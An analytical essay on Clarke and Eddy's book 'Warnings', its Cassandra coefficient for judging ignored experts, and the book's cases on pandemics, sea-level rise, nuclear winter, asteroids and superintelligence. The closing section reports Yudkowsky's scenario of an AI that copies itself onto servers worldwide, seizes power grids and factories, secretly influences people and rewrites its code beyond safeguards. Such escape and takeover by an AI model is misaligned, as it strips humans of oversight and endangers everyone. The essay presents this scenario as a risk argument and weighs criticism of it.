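# Superintelligence and the other future catastrophes in Clarke and Eddy's "Warnings"

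## How "Warnings" identifies an ignored expert

*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), by the former White House security officials Richard A. Clarke and R.P. Eddy, is about experts who foresee a disaster and fail to get anyone in authority to act. Clarke served under four presidents, from Ronald Reagan to George W. Bush, and was national coordinator for counterterrorism when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on September 11, 2001. Eddy, a former director at the National Security Council, runs the business intelligence firm Ergo. Clarke had himself struggled to get officials to act on a warning. He recalled on The Jordan Harbinger Show, a podcast, that he sent a memo in January 2001, four days into the George W. Bush administration, asking for an urgent cabinet-level meeting about al-Qaeda, which did not take place until September 4.

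Clarke and Eddy play this episode down in *Warnings*, pointing out that many others, including the director of the CIA, were giving the same warning, and that none of them could predict the time, place or method of the attack. They were interested instead in a pattern across many fields, in which investigators looking back at a disaster kept finding an expert who had predicted it. They call an expert a Cassandra if that person has data, correctly foresees a disaster and is ignored. The name comes from the Trojan princess whom Apollo cursed to see the future and never be believed.

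The first half of the book tells seven such stories: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of the Islamic State (ISIS), Bernie Madoff's investment fraud and the financial crisis of 2008. Clarke and Eddy draw a checklist from these cases. In the second half, they apply it to seven experts who were making predictions in 2017 about artificial intelligence, pandemics, sea-level rise, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, gene editing and the growing number of devices connected to the internet. They treat these experts only as candidates, decline to endorse their predictions and leave the verdict to the reader.

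### The Cassandra coefficient

Clarke and Eddy call their checklist the Cassandra coefficient. Its four groups of factors cover the warning itself, the decision makers who hear it, the expert who gives it and the critics who reject it. The user rates each group as high, medium, low or absent, according to Joshua Sinai's review in *The Washington Times* (2017). Larry Garber (2017), who reviewed the book for the national security journal *PRISM*, notes that Clarke and Eddy reject any formula and rely on the analyst's subjective judgment.

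Clarke told his podcast host that the checklist was "like a 22 box matrix", but he seems to have been speaking loosely. Sinai and Garber both count 24 factors, and so does the full list that Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, gives in a book review on his blog, Bayesian Investor. Sorted into the four groups, they are:

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | Response availability; initial occurrence syndrome; erroneous consensus; magnitude overload; outlandishness; invisible obvious |
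| The decision makers | Diffusion of responsibility; agenda inertia; complexity mismatch; ideological response rejection; profiles in cowardice; satisficing; inability to discern the unusual |
| The expert | Proven technical expert; off-putting personality; data-driven; orthogonal thinker; questioner; sense of personal responsibility; high anxiety |
| The critics | Scientific reticence; personal or professional investment; non-expert rejection; "now is not the time" fallacy |

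Most of the factors in the first group are reasons why people disbelieve a warning. Initial occurrence syndrome (Clarke also says "first occurrence syndrome") is disbelief in an event because it has never happened before. Clarke gives the example of Charlie Allen, the US intelligence officer responsible for warnings. In July 1990, Allen concluded from satellite photographs and intercepted communications that Iraq was about to invade Kuwait, but CIA analysts answered that no Arab state had ever invaded another. Outlandishness leads people to dismiss a warning because it sounds like fiction. Clarke complains that people think of *The Terminator* when they hear about dangerous AI, and of *Waterworld* when they hear about rising seas. Magnitude overload occurs when the predicted event is too large for people to take in.

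Among decision makers, diffusion of responsibility means that no person or body clearly has the job of acting. In a talk that MIT News reported in *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke gave the example of a data scientist who repeatedly told the credit bureau Equifax that hackers could get into its systems, but several people shared the duty to respond. Agenda inertia is leaders' reluctance to drop the plans they came into office with, which is how Clarke explains the slow response to his own memo. Ideological response rejection occurs when people refuse to believe in a problem because they dislike the only available remedy, such as higher taxes or new regulation. Satisficing means answering a threat with a step that is too small for it, usually commissioning another study.

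Clarke considers the expert the most important of the four groups. He told Big Think, an online video publisher, that the typical Cassandra is internationally recognized in the field, has never predicted a disaster before and often runs the program that collects the relevant data. Eddy told the podcaster James Altucher that Cassandras also tend to question what most people believe, feel personally responsible and often have an off-putting personality. An Israeli psychiatrist gave Clarke and Eddy the term "sentinel intelligence" for the underlying temperament, which he finds in anxious people who function well. Such a person smells smoke in a restaurant before the other diners do and pulls the fire alarm.

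A scorer should look at what the critics attack. Some find errors in the data, which counts against the warning. Others dismiss the expert out of hand, or have money at stake, as the scientists on the tobacco industry's payroll did. The philosopher Huw Price gives similar advice about novel risks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). People whose interests a warning threatens have a reason to disparage the messenger, he argues, so a decision maker should expect some attacks on character whatever the merits of the case. The subtlest factor in this group is scientific reticence, a reluctance to endorse or act on a warning before the evidence is complete. Clarke attributes it to the critics, while Garber attaches it to the predictor, who in his account has rushed ahead of complete data or proper protocol. The two descriptions fit the same dispute seen from opposite sides, so a scorer who has not decided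 which side is right will have trouble rating this factor.

### Harry Markopolos and Bernie Madoff

The Madoff case illustrates the checklist well, because Clarke has described it at length and an outsider has scored it. Madoff was a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange and a prominent donor to charity. He ran an investment fund that was a Ponzi scheme, in which money from new clients pays the supposed profits of earlier ones. Harry Markopolos, a little-known financial analyst in Boston, noticed that the fund reported gains whether the stock market rose or fell. He calculated how improbable this record was and took his results six times to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which turned him away. According to Clarke, the SEC used his analysis after the scheme collapsed.

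Clarke puts much of the blame on complexity mismatch, which occurs when decision makers lack the training to follow the evidence. Markopolos brought formulas and charts to an office of SEC lawyers. His low standing also hurt him, since he was accusing Madoff, one of the best-known men on Wall Street. Clarke thinks the lawyers would have paid more attention if a former colleague or classmate of theirs had introduced him. Clarke also lists Madoff's fraud as an example of first occurrence syndrome.

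McCluskey went through the same case factor by factor and got a different result. He judged that ten of the 24 factors supported the warning, eight clearly did not, and the other six were unclear but probably did not. He rated the factors for the expert high, with five of seven in Markopolos's favor, and those for the decision makers moderate, with three of seven. He rated the factors for the critics and the warning low, with one of four and one of six. He concluded that the book's advice would have led him to give warnings about Madoff somewhat low priority.

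Some of the gap comes from the facts each man stresses. McCluskey put a question mark beside complexity mismatch because, he argues, the SEC didn't need to understand the mathematics. It could have noticed that many finance experts distrusted Madoff and asked them for simple ways to catch him lying. Clarke counts initial occurrence syndrome as present, while McCluskey considers it clearly absent. Either answer is defensible, since Ponzi schemes were old but one of this size, run by a man of this standing, was new. If two informed people can disagree this much about a case whose ending they both know, they are unlikely to agree about a prediction for 2050. McCluskey expected Clarke and Eddy to dispute some of his scores, and thought they should not be surprised when their advice produces disagreement.

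### What the score measures

A decision maker who hears a warning needs to know whether the expert is credible, whether the warning is likely to be ignored, and how probable and how bad the event is. Clarke and Eddy describe the coefficient as a score for the likelihood that a person is a Cassandra "whose warning is likely accurate, but is at risk of being ignored." This description combines the first two questions, and reviewers have interpreted it differently. Shelf Awareness (2017), a book-trade newsletter, says the coefficient assesses the risk that decision makers will ignore a prediction, while a blog post from IBM says it assesses how likely the predicted event is.

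The factors fit the Shelf Awareness reading best. Nearly all those listed under the warning and the decision makers concern the risk that a warning will be ignored. Credibility depends on a few factors in the expert's group, chiefly technical standing and reliance on data, and on the quality of the critics' objections. Clarke's remarks follow the same division. He names the expert's qualities as decisive when he discusses who is right. To explain why experts get ignored, as in his essay *Cultivating Cassandras* for The Pennsylvania Gazette, he names ideology, existing agendas, the size of the problem and its apparent novelty.

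Adding the two together is a problem because cranks also score highly for likely neglect. An outlandish prediction from an abrasive outsider whom other experts reject gets points for likely neglect, and a crank's prediction has all of those features. They can explain why people ignored an expert who was right, but they are not evidence that a prediction is correct.

"Warnings" uses even the word "ignored" loosely. A reader's review on Mal Warwick on Books objects that the book's Cassandras were anything but ignored, although some worked for decades to get a hearing. But Clarke and Eddy divide the response to a warning into hearing it, believing it and acting on it, and they count a token response as a failure.

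None of the factors in the list gives a probability or an estimate of damage. Magnitude overload comes closest, but it concerns how the size of a threat puts people off. Specialists in natural hazards base their warning systems on both quantities. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* defines a warning system as a rule that turns a forecast of the hazard, and the loss attached to each combination of warning and outcome, into a decision. Two warnings could get the same Cassandra score even if one event were ten times as likely as the other and would kill a thousand times as many people. The coefficient can therefore help decide which experts to listen to, but not how much to spend on the threats they predict.

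### Hindsight and false alarms

Clarke and Eddy chose their seven past cases knowing how each had ended. Every case includes a disaster and an expert who predicted it, so the traits these experts share may be equally common among experts who predicted disasters that never came. The American Institute for Economic Research published an essay making this complaint about the similar heroes in Michael Lewis's books, arguing that very few of the people who foresee terrible things turn out to be brilliant seers. A reader of Clarke's Pennsylvania Gazette essay wrote that he could start a blog for every major city, forecast an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few of them without deserving any attention.

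The value of the test depends heavily on how often false warnings also have the Cassandra features. Let *p* be the share of expert warnings that are true, *t* the chance that a true warning has the features, and *f* the chance that a false warning has them. Among warnings with the features, the share that are true is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that one warning in a hundred is true and that 90 percent of true warnings have the features. If 30 percent of false warnings also have them, a warning with the features has about a 3 percent chance of being true. If only 3 percent of false warnings have them, the chance is about 23 percent. The seven past cases give some evidence about *t* but none about *f*. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford, writes in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that the quality of a warning signal depends on its rates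 of both false positives and false negatives, and *Warnings* gives neither rate.

McCluskey meets this problem in his work. The chapter on the financial crisis features an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse. McCluskey replies that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning about one company or another, and he ignores most of them because he sees too little difference between the prescient warnings and the mistaken ones. He also points to a comparison that Clarke and Eddy might have used. In Japan, at least one person who warned about tsunamis was believed, and a nuclear site was adequately protected as a result. The only difference McCluskey could find between that person and the ignored experts was that the successful one sounded more confident, or perhaps louder.

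Knowing the outcome also distorts the choice of traits. In the experiments in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, people who learned how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely to have happened. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant. Anyone who looks for telltale signs in Markopolos's story after Madoff's arrest likewise knows how it turned out.

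Clarke and Eddy write that most predictions of doom deserve to be ignored, and that people have heeded some warnings that proved false. According to McCluskey, however, the book gives only a little attention to failed warnings. One is Y2K, the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Y2K is hard to use as evidence for or against heeding warnings, because programmers repaired many systems beforehand, and people tend to play down a risk that somebody has helped them avert.

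The other is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which Paul Ehrlich predicted a rise in famines from the 1970s. Ehrlich was a Stanford entomologist known to his peers for research on butterflies and flowering plants, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Scorers could disagree about his expertise, because he was working outside his specialty but was a scientist at a leading university with data on population growth. His book sold millions of copies, so he was hardly ignored, but that has no bearing on whether he was right. McCluskey doubts that the advice in *Warnings* would prevent similar mistakes.

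Clarke says other experts should test the data to guard against false alarms. He would first check that the person is a recognized authority with nothing to gain financially from the proposed remedy. Then he would convene specialists from the same field and neighboring ones to examine the data, try to reproduce it and collect more. If none of them could credibly fault it, he would start planning to limit the damage. He told Big Think that all the Cassandras he interviewed hoped to be wrong and asked others to find the mistake in their data.

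This is better protection than anything in the checklist, because it depends on the evidence rather than on the expert's character or how others respond to them. It works well when the data show something already happening. Allen could point to Iraqi units moving in secret, in ways that made sense only as preparation for war. It works less well when experts accept the data but dispute what follows from them, as they often do with unprecedented events.

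Clarke also sets a low standard for taking a claim seriously. He told his podcast host that he had looked into theories that the journalist Michael Hastings was murdered and that one of the Oklahoma City bombers had met an al-Qaeda bomb maker in the Philippines. He could not disprove either, so he kept both open. A rule that keeps every claim nobody can refute will keep many false ones. McCluskey had a similar experience when he began applying the coefficient to other warnings. He answered "maybe" each time, including for warnings about al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s and for the old hoax about the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", which is water.

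The harm from false warnings depends on how people respond to a "maybe". The mildest response Clarke and Eddy recommend is surveillance, or watching for further evidence, followed by hedging, mitigation and prevention. Watching a hundred doubtful risks may cost little, but rebuilding a coastline or halting a technology because of one of them requires an estimate of its probability and damage, which the coefficient leaves out.

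## Pandemics, sea-level rise, nuclear winter and asteroids

Four of the seven experts warned about threats that other scientists have also tried to measure, so readers can check both the predictions and the way Clarke and Eddy reported them. COVID-19 broke out less than three years after *Warnings* appeared and confirmed the most useful part of the pandemic warning. Clarke's figure for sea-level rise and Eddy's for nuclear winter are much more alarming than those in the research behind them. Governments had begun to act on the asteroid threat decades before the book.

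### Pandemics

The book's Cassandra for pandemics is Laurie Garrett, a journalist who did doctoral research in immunology before going into radio. Her reporting on the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire won a Pulitzer Prize. Garrett told the columnist Frank Bruni (2020) that she was "a double Cassandra." Bruni notes that Clarke and Eddy credit her with foreseeing both the impact of HIV and the global spread of more contagious pathogens.

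Laurie Garrett's argument goes back to a 1989 meeting in Washington, where virologists described a series of puzzling new viruses. According to her website, she came away convinced that HIV was an early example of a wider problem. In *The Coming Plague* (1994), she argued that people were giving microbes new opportunities by clearing forests, crowding into cities, traveling more and misusing antibiotics. Garrett (2018) recalls in *Human arrogance and epidemics* that medical leaders of the time mocked such warnings and treated HIV as an exception.

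By 2017 she was warning more specifically that the risk from deadly microbes was rising while governments were getting worse at detecting and responding to them, according to a passage that a Goodreads review appears to take from the book. She says there that only the ability to detect and respond will matter in the next pandemic.

The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who directs the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP) at the University of Minnesota, had been giving a similar warning since 2005. He worried most about influenza, and told Infection Control Today that it had caused at least 30 pandemics since the 16th century. Mike Leavitt, a former US health secretary, gave a lower count of ten pandemics of all kinds in 300 years in CIDRAP's *Osterholm plays detective, general in 'Deadliest Enemy' book*. Even at Leavitt's rate, if pandemics arrive at random, the chance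 of at least one in any decade is about 28 percent. An expert who says that a pandemic will come someday is therefore unlikely to be wrong, and deserves only modest credit when one does.

Garrett's claim about weak public health systems was riskier, and it drew the most pointed objection. McCluskey complained on Bayesian Investor that the chapter was vague about whether governments were preparing adequately. The chapter quoted well-informed people who said governments were not, but McCluskey would expect such complaints however well governments prepared.

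COVID-19 settled this in Garrett's favor, at least for the United States. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an assessment by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and two partner organizations, ranked the United States first for preparedness. A few months later American authorities could not test enough people to find outbreaks and trace contacts. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, considers this failure one of two main reasons why the disease killed more people there than in most comparable countries. Osterholm (2020), in *Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold*, wrote that leaders had failed to prepare over many years and then failed to react when the virus was plainly on its way.

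The damage was on the scale these experts had feared. PreventionWeb's *The world must prepare now for the next pandemic* puts the toll for 2020 at 2 million deaths and $20 trillion. The World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated about 15 million excess deaths across 2020 and 2021, including people who died without a diagnosis or because hospitals were full. The warnings were less accurate about the details. Osterholm expected influenza, though he had listed SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, among the possible causes. Scientists also produced effective vaccines within a year, much faster than most experts thought possible.

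It is harder to say that anyone ignored Garrett. *The Coming Plague* spent 19 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and she helped the George W. Bush administration with its plan for pandemic influenza. Eddy told Big Think that COVID-19 was the most foreseeable catastrophe he could think of. Officials had heard the general warning many times, and some people had grown tired of it. *Pandemic panics*, an opinion column published in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer* on February 15, 2020, described the reactions to SARS, Ebola, Zika and the new coronavirus as out of proportion to the harm. The WHO declared a pandemic less than four weeks later.

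Governments have responded unevenly since. WHO member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the rules for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines to a later annex. The United States closed its foreign aid agency, which had paid for disease surveillance abroad, and left the WHO in January 2026. In his next book, Osterholm imagines a pandemic virus deadlier than the one that causes COVID-19, according to CIDRAP's *In the wake of COVID, Osterholm takes on 'The Big One'*.

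### Sea-level rise

James Hansen, the former head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told Congress in 1988 that human activity was warming the climate. Clarke said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that the UN's climate model allowed for about a meter of sea-level rise by 2100, but that Hansen thought six to nine meters was more likely.

Hansen's research does not contain that forecast. The range describes the Eemian, a warm period that ended about 115,000 years ago. Hansen (2017), in *Scientific Reticence*, writes that the sea then stood 6 to 9 meters higher than today, although the planet was at most slightly warmer. His 2016 paper, *Ice Melt, Sea Level Rise and Superstorms*, predicts "several meters" over 50 to 150 years if fossil fuel emissions stay high. Clarke came closer in his essay for The Pennsylvania Gazette, where he correctly linked 5 to 9 meters to the Eemian but added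 that Hansen thought we could see this in as little as 50 years. Eddy and Clarke (2017) are most careful in *Is This ‘Cassandra’ Right About Climate Change?*, where they write that Hansen expects a high potential for one meter around mid-century, a faster rise after that, and an "eventual" 5 to 9 meters, with no date.

Hansen expects so much sea-level rise because melting can cause more melting. Fresh meltwater is lighter than salt water, so it spreads over the surface of the ocean around Antarctica and traps heat below. The warmer deep water melts the floating ice shelves from underneath. These shelves hold back the glaciers behind them, so as the shelves thin, the glaciers slide faster into the sea and release more fresh water. In parts of Antarctica, the ground under the ice also slopes downward inland, so a retreating glacier exposes ever thicker ice to the ocean.

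A process like this could make ice loss double at regular intervals. If melting ice raises the sea by *r* a year at the start and the rate doubles every *T* years, the total rise from ice after *t* years is *rT*(2^(*t*/*T*) − 1) / ln 2. Ice sheets now add roughly 1 millimeter a year. Over 80 years, a doubling time of 40 years gives 17 centimeters, 20 years gives 43 centimeters, and 10 years gives 3.7 meters. Hansen and his coauthors considered this range of doubling times, and conceded that the record was too short to confirm that ice loss was growing exponentially.

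Clarke and Eddy asked other experts what was wrong with Hansen's work. By Clarke's account in Big Think's *Chicken Little or Cassandra?*, none of them faulted the data, but they said he was making leaps of faith and relying on simulation, without an experiment that others could repeat. Hansen replied by asking whether they wanted him to melt Greenland several times. He said that by the time there was real-world proof, it would be too late to act.

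This is a good answer to anyone who demands an experiment, but the simulations in the 2016 paper did not work out how fast the ice would melt. Hansen and his colleagues chose a doubling time, fed the resulting meltwater into a climate model and studied its effect on the ocean and the weather. The model therefore supports the claim that meltwater warms the deep ocean, but the case for rapid doubling depends on a short run of measurements and on the Eemian, when the sea may have taken many centuries to rise.

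Hansen thinks his colleagues hold back from alarming conclusions. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007), he argues that journals more readily accept papers full of caveats, though he admits he could not see how to prove that reticence exists. A writer on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, was unconvinced and thought that the usual examples, including sea level, showed a preference for effects that scientists can quantify over ones they can only describe.

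Ice loss does not appear to have been doubling every ten years since 2017. Eddy and Clarke reported that Antarctica was losing 127 billion tons of ice a year and Greenland 286 billion, or 413 billion together. NASA's averages since 2002 now total about 400 billion. If losses had doubled every ten years, the extra years of data should have raised the average by about 40 percent. Unusually heavy snowfall in Antarctica in the early 2020s accounts for part of the difference, so losses could still start growing faster again. But a NASA-led team found that the rate of global sea-level rise had doubled in 30 years, from about 2.1 millimeters a year in 1993 to 4.5 in 2023.

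Official projections remain well below Hansen's. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, projected a likely rise by 2100 of 0.28 to 0.55 meters with very low emissions and 0.63 to 1.01 meters with very high ones. It expected only about 0.2 meters by 2050, a fifth of the rise that Eddy and Clarke reported from Hansen for around that time. But it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100, because scientists do not understand well how ice sheets collapse.

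Eddy and Clarke cited scenarios of 2.0 to 2.7 meters of sea-level rise from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) as a sign that scientists were coming to agree with Hansen. In 2022, NOAA and other agencies dropped their most extreme scenario, 2.5 meters by 2100, because newer research made it less plausible. Hansen has kept to his view. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues warned that the Atlantic current system that carries heat northward could shut down within 20 to 30 years, and that this would make several meters of sea-level rise unavoidable.

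City planners can act before this dispute is settled, since even a one-meter rise would flood many coastal districts. Hansen's forecasts about society deserve less weight. When Clarke and Eddy asked whether the loss of coastal cities would bring economic collapse, he answered that the world could become "practically ungovernable." McCluskey saw no sign that Hansen had data to support his views on how people would cope with flooding.

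### Nuclear winter

Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, studies how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the weather. Eddy summarized Robock's warning in InsideHook's *‘Warnings’ Delivered by New Book* (2017), saying the world could have a nuclear winter if India and Pakistan threw "five nuclear weapons at each other."

Robock and his colleagues modeled a war with 100 nuclear bombs in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007). Each country exploded 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. The fires put 5 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, which may be where Eddy got the number five. The Earth's average surface temperature fell by 1.25°C in the model and was still half a degree below normal ten years later. If the effect is proportional to the number of bombs, five of them would cool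 the planet by less than a tenth of a degree. They could kill hundreds of thousands of people directly, but they would not cause a nuclear winter.

According to the theory, firestorms in burning cities would carry huge amounts of smoke high enough to affect the weather for years, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its introduction to a podcast with Robock and his colleague Brian Toon. Because soot is black, sunlight heats it and the air around it, and the smoke keeps rising into the stratosphere, where no rain falls to wash it out. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures drop, rainfall declines and frosts shorten the growing season. Famine could then spread to countries that had no part in the war, especially if countries with food stopped exporting it.

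Later studies used bigger arsenals. In *How an India-Pakistan nuclear war could start—and have global consequences* (2019), Robock, Toon and colleagues estimated that a war with about 250 weapons would kill 50 to 125 million people directly, depending on whether the bombs had yields of 15, 50 or 100 kilotons. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others combined the climate results with models of crops and fisheries, and assumed that countries stopped trading food. They found that about 250 million people would starve after the original 100-bomb war, and roughly 900 million to 2 billion after a war with 250. In his 2025 book *Earth in Flames*, Robock puts the toll from starvation at 1 to 3 billion for a war between India and Pakistan, and 6 billion for one between Russia, NATO and the United States.

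All these figures depend on how much soot gets into the stratosphere, which nobody can test by experiment. Robock (2010), in *Nuclear winter*, acknowledges this and points to partial analogs, such as forest fires and dust storms on Mars. An earlier analog had counted against the theory. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who co-wrote the original nuclear winter research, warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across much of Asia. It stayed in the lower atmosphere and soon washed out. Defenders of the theory reply that scattered oil fires do not produce the single powerful updraft of a burning city. Better evidence for the theory came in 2017, when smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometers over two months as the sun heated it, much as Robock's models would predict.

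The most direct challenge came in 2018 from Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who simulated the fires themselves for the same 100-bomb war, using a suburb of Atlanta as the target. Most of the soot in their simulation stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was small. Robock's group objected that the suburb held far less fuel than a dense South Asian city and that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes, while a real city would burn for hours. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the effect on the climate varied greatly with the amount of fuel on the ground, which suggests that both teams could be right about the fires they chose.

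At the request of Congress, the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee traced the effects of nuclear explosions through fires, smoke and climate to crops and human society. It found large gaps in data and models, including how much material would burn and how high the soot would rise, and recommended research to close them. The committee did not endorse Robock's death tolls, but it did not dismiss the danger either. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

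Robock can more plausibly say he was ignored than Garrett or Hansen can. He complained to Kazel, who interviewed him for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, that officials and even fellow scientists had often responded to his findings with apathy. War has meanwhile become easier to imagine. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. In *India and Pakistan Remind Us We Need to Stop the Risk*, Robock and Xia (2025) called on the United States during the fighting to take its missiles off hair-trigger alert and negotiate cuts to its arsenal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

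### Asteroids

Of these four threats, asteroid impact has the best-known odds. In a 1994 paper, Clark Chapman and NASA planetary scientist David Morrison estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that an asteroid or comet about 2 kilometers wide would strike in the next century and kill a large part of humanity. If such an impact killed a quarter of today's population, the long-run average would be about 2,000 deaths a year. Without calculating expected deaths, Clarke also argues in Big Think's *3 Dire Warnings That Could Stop Global Catastrophe* that an extinction-level asteroid deserves more attention than its low probability suggests.

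Smaller objects strike far more often. NASA's approximate figures are:

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Likely damage | Share found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 meters | 100 years | Broken windows and injuries | Under 1 percent |
| 50 meters | 1,000 years | Destruction of a city | Under 10 percent |
| 140 meters | 20,000 years | Devastation of a region | A little under half |
| 1 kilometer | 700,000 years | Worldwide crop failure | About 95 percent |
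| 10 kilometers | 100 million years | Mass extinction | Probably all |

An asteroid does damage through the energy of its collision. A large impact would also throw up dust and soot that block sunlight, with effects similar to nuclear winter. In 2013, a small asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded in the air over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass.

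Few scientists disputed any of this in 2017, but Clarke says Morrison had struggled for 20 years to get people to take the subject seriously. There was also a respectable argument for putting other problems first. Garber observed that governments tend to put ending extreme poverty or educating every child ahead of preparing for an asteroid, and that NASA already had experts on the problem.

Morrison had got much of what he asked for. He chaired a 1992 study for NASA that proposed a systematic search for large asteroids. In 1998 the agency set out to find 90 percent of those wider than a kilometer, and it reached that goal around 2010. Astronomers can calculate the path of each asteroid they find, and none of the large ones found so far will hit the Earth in the next century. About 5 percent have not been found, so the search has cut the estimated risk from large asteroids about twentyfold.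 The remaining danger comes from those and from comets.

Progress on smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those wider than 140 meters by 2020, and the agency is only about halfway to that goal. Many of them approach from the direction of the sun, where telescopes on the ground cannot see them. NASA plans to launch an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, no earlier than September 2027 to look for them.

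NASA has also shown that it can push an asteroid. On September 26, 2022, its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little under 600 kilograms, crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters wide that circles a larger one. The collision shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by 32 minutes, when NASA would have considered a change of 73 seconds a success. The change was that large partly because debris flying off the surface pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction.

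The method requires plenty of warning. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimeters per second. The same change would move an asteroid about 850 kilometers off course in ten years, or perhaps three times as far because its orbital period would also change. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers, so preventing a direct hit by an object of this size would take several spacecraft or an earlier start.

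Astronomers got practice in early 2025 with 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters wide that they had discovered the previous December. On February 18, NASA put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1 percent, the highest it had ever given for an object that size or larger. Within a week, further observations had brought the figure close to zero.

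## Superintelligence, connected infrastructure and gene editing

Astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact from craters and telescope surveys. The last three experts in *Warnings* worry about technologies that people are still developing, and they have much less evidence. Two argue mainly from what a technology might do. The third has a long list of past incidents that few outsiders can check.

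### Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence

The book's expert on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He worries about superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Clarke and Eddy summarized his argument in a 2017 commentary for the technology news site GeekWire.

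Superintelligence would begin with software that improves software. Clarke told Big Think that Google already had AI writing programs for further AI, and that people there were afraid they did not fully understand how it worked. A system good enough at this could build a better system, which would be better still at building the next one. The result would be a rapid rise in AI capability, called an intelligence explosion. Clarke and Eddy leave open whether this would happen gradually or "within the first second of being turned on."

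Humans dominate other animals because humans are the smartest, so Yudkowsky expects that people would survive only at the whim of a smarter AI. It could harm people without hating them, in pursuit of some goal of its own. As he told Clarke and Eddy, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He fears that it would copy itself onto servers around the world, use the internet to take over power grids, telephone networks and factories, and secretly influence people's decisions.

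By then it would be too late to add safeguards, because the system could rewrite its own code. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky said it could be five, forty or sixty years away, and Clarke and Eddy describe waiting to find out as a form of satisficing.

The commentary has little on why a machine built to be useful would become indifferent to people. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, address this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains their reasoning. Engineers do not write a language model's behavior line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and they cannot tell from those numbers what else the training has produced. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, as a chess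 program pursues a win. Those goals may not be the intended ones. Evolution favored people who survived and reproduced, yet people crave ice cream, which helps with neither. Training for helpfulness could likewise produce a system that pursues something else when its circumstances change. Kraus replies that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, test the system and change it.

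### The remedies, and two mistakes in the book

Yudkowsky's remedy in the commentary is "friendly AI", a system designed from the start with ethical goals that survive every later change to its code. He was pretty sure he would fail to achieve this. In the Big Think talk, Clarke credits him with a second remedy, an international treaty that would limit AI development and have observers check compliance. Garber found that the book itself paid little attention to global governance of AI.

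McCluskey, in his review on Bayesian Investor, thought the chapter explained Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but found two mistakes. One is the statement that Yudkowsky wants a "system of checks and balances" to keep an advanced AI auditable and controllable. Checks and balances work in politics because institutions of similar power restrain one another, but in Yudkowsky's scenario one system becomes far more capable than everybody else. McCluskey compares this to mice trying to control humans by setting up checks and balances among them. Friendly AI differs because a system with the right goals would not try to escape control.

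The other mistake is more serious. In a passage McCluskey quotes, Clarke and Eddy claim that nearly every expert in the field expects an intelligence explosion within seventy years, and that most expect it by 2040. McCluskey replied that fewer than half of these experts predicted an intelligence explosion at all, and he suspected that Clarke and Eddy had confused it with human-level AI.

Surveys from the time support him. The date may come from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), which asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 50 percent chance was 2040. Asked separately how soon superintelligence would follow if human-level machines arrived, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance within two years and 75 percent within thirty. Multiplying the medians gives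 a rough 5 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2040 and lead to superintelligence within two years. Even the 2040 date was partly a result of the sample, because 72 of the 170 had attended conferences on general AI that drew people hopeful about building it. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050.

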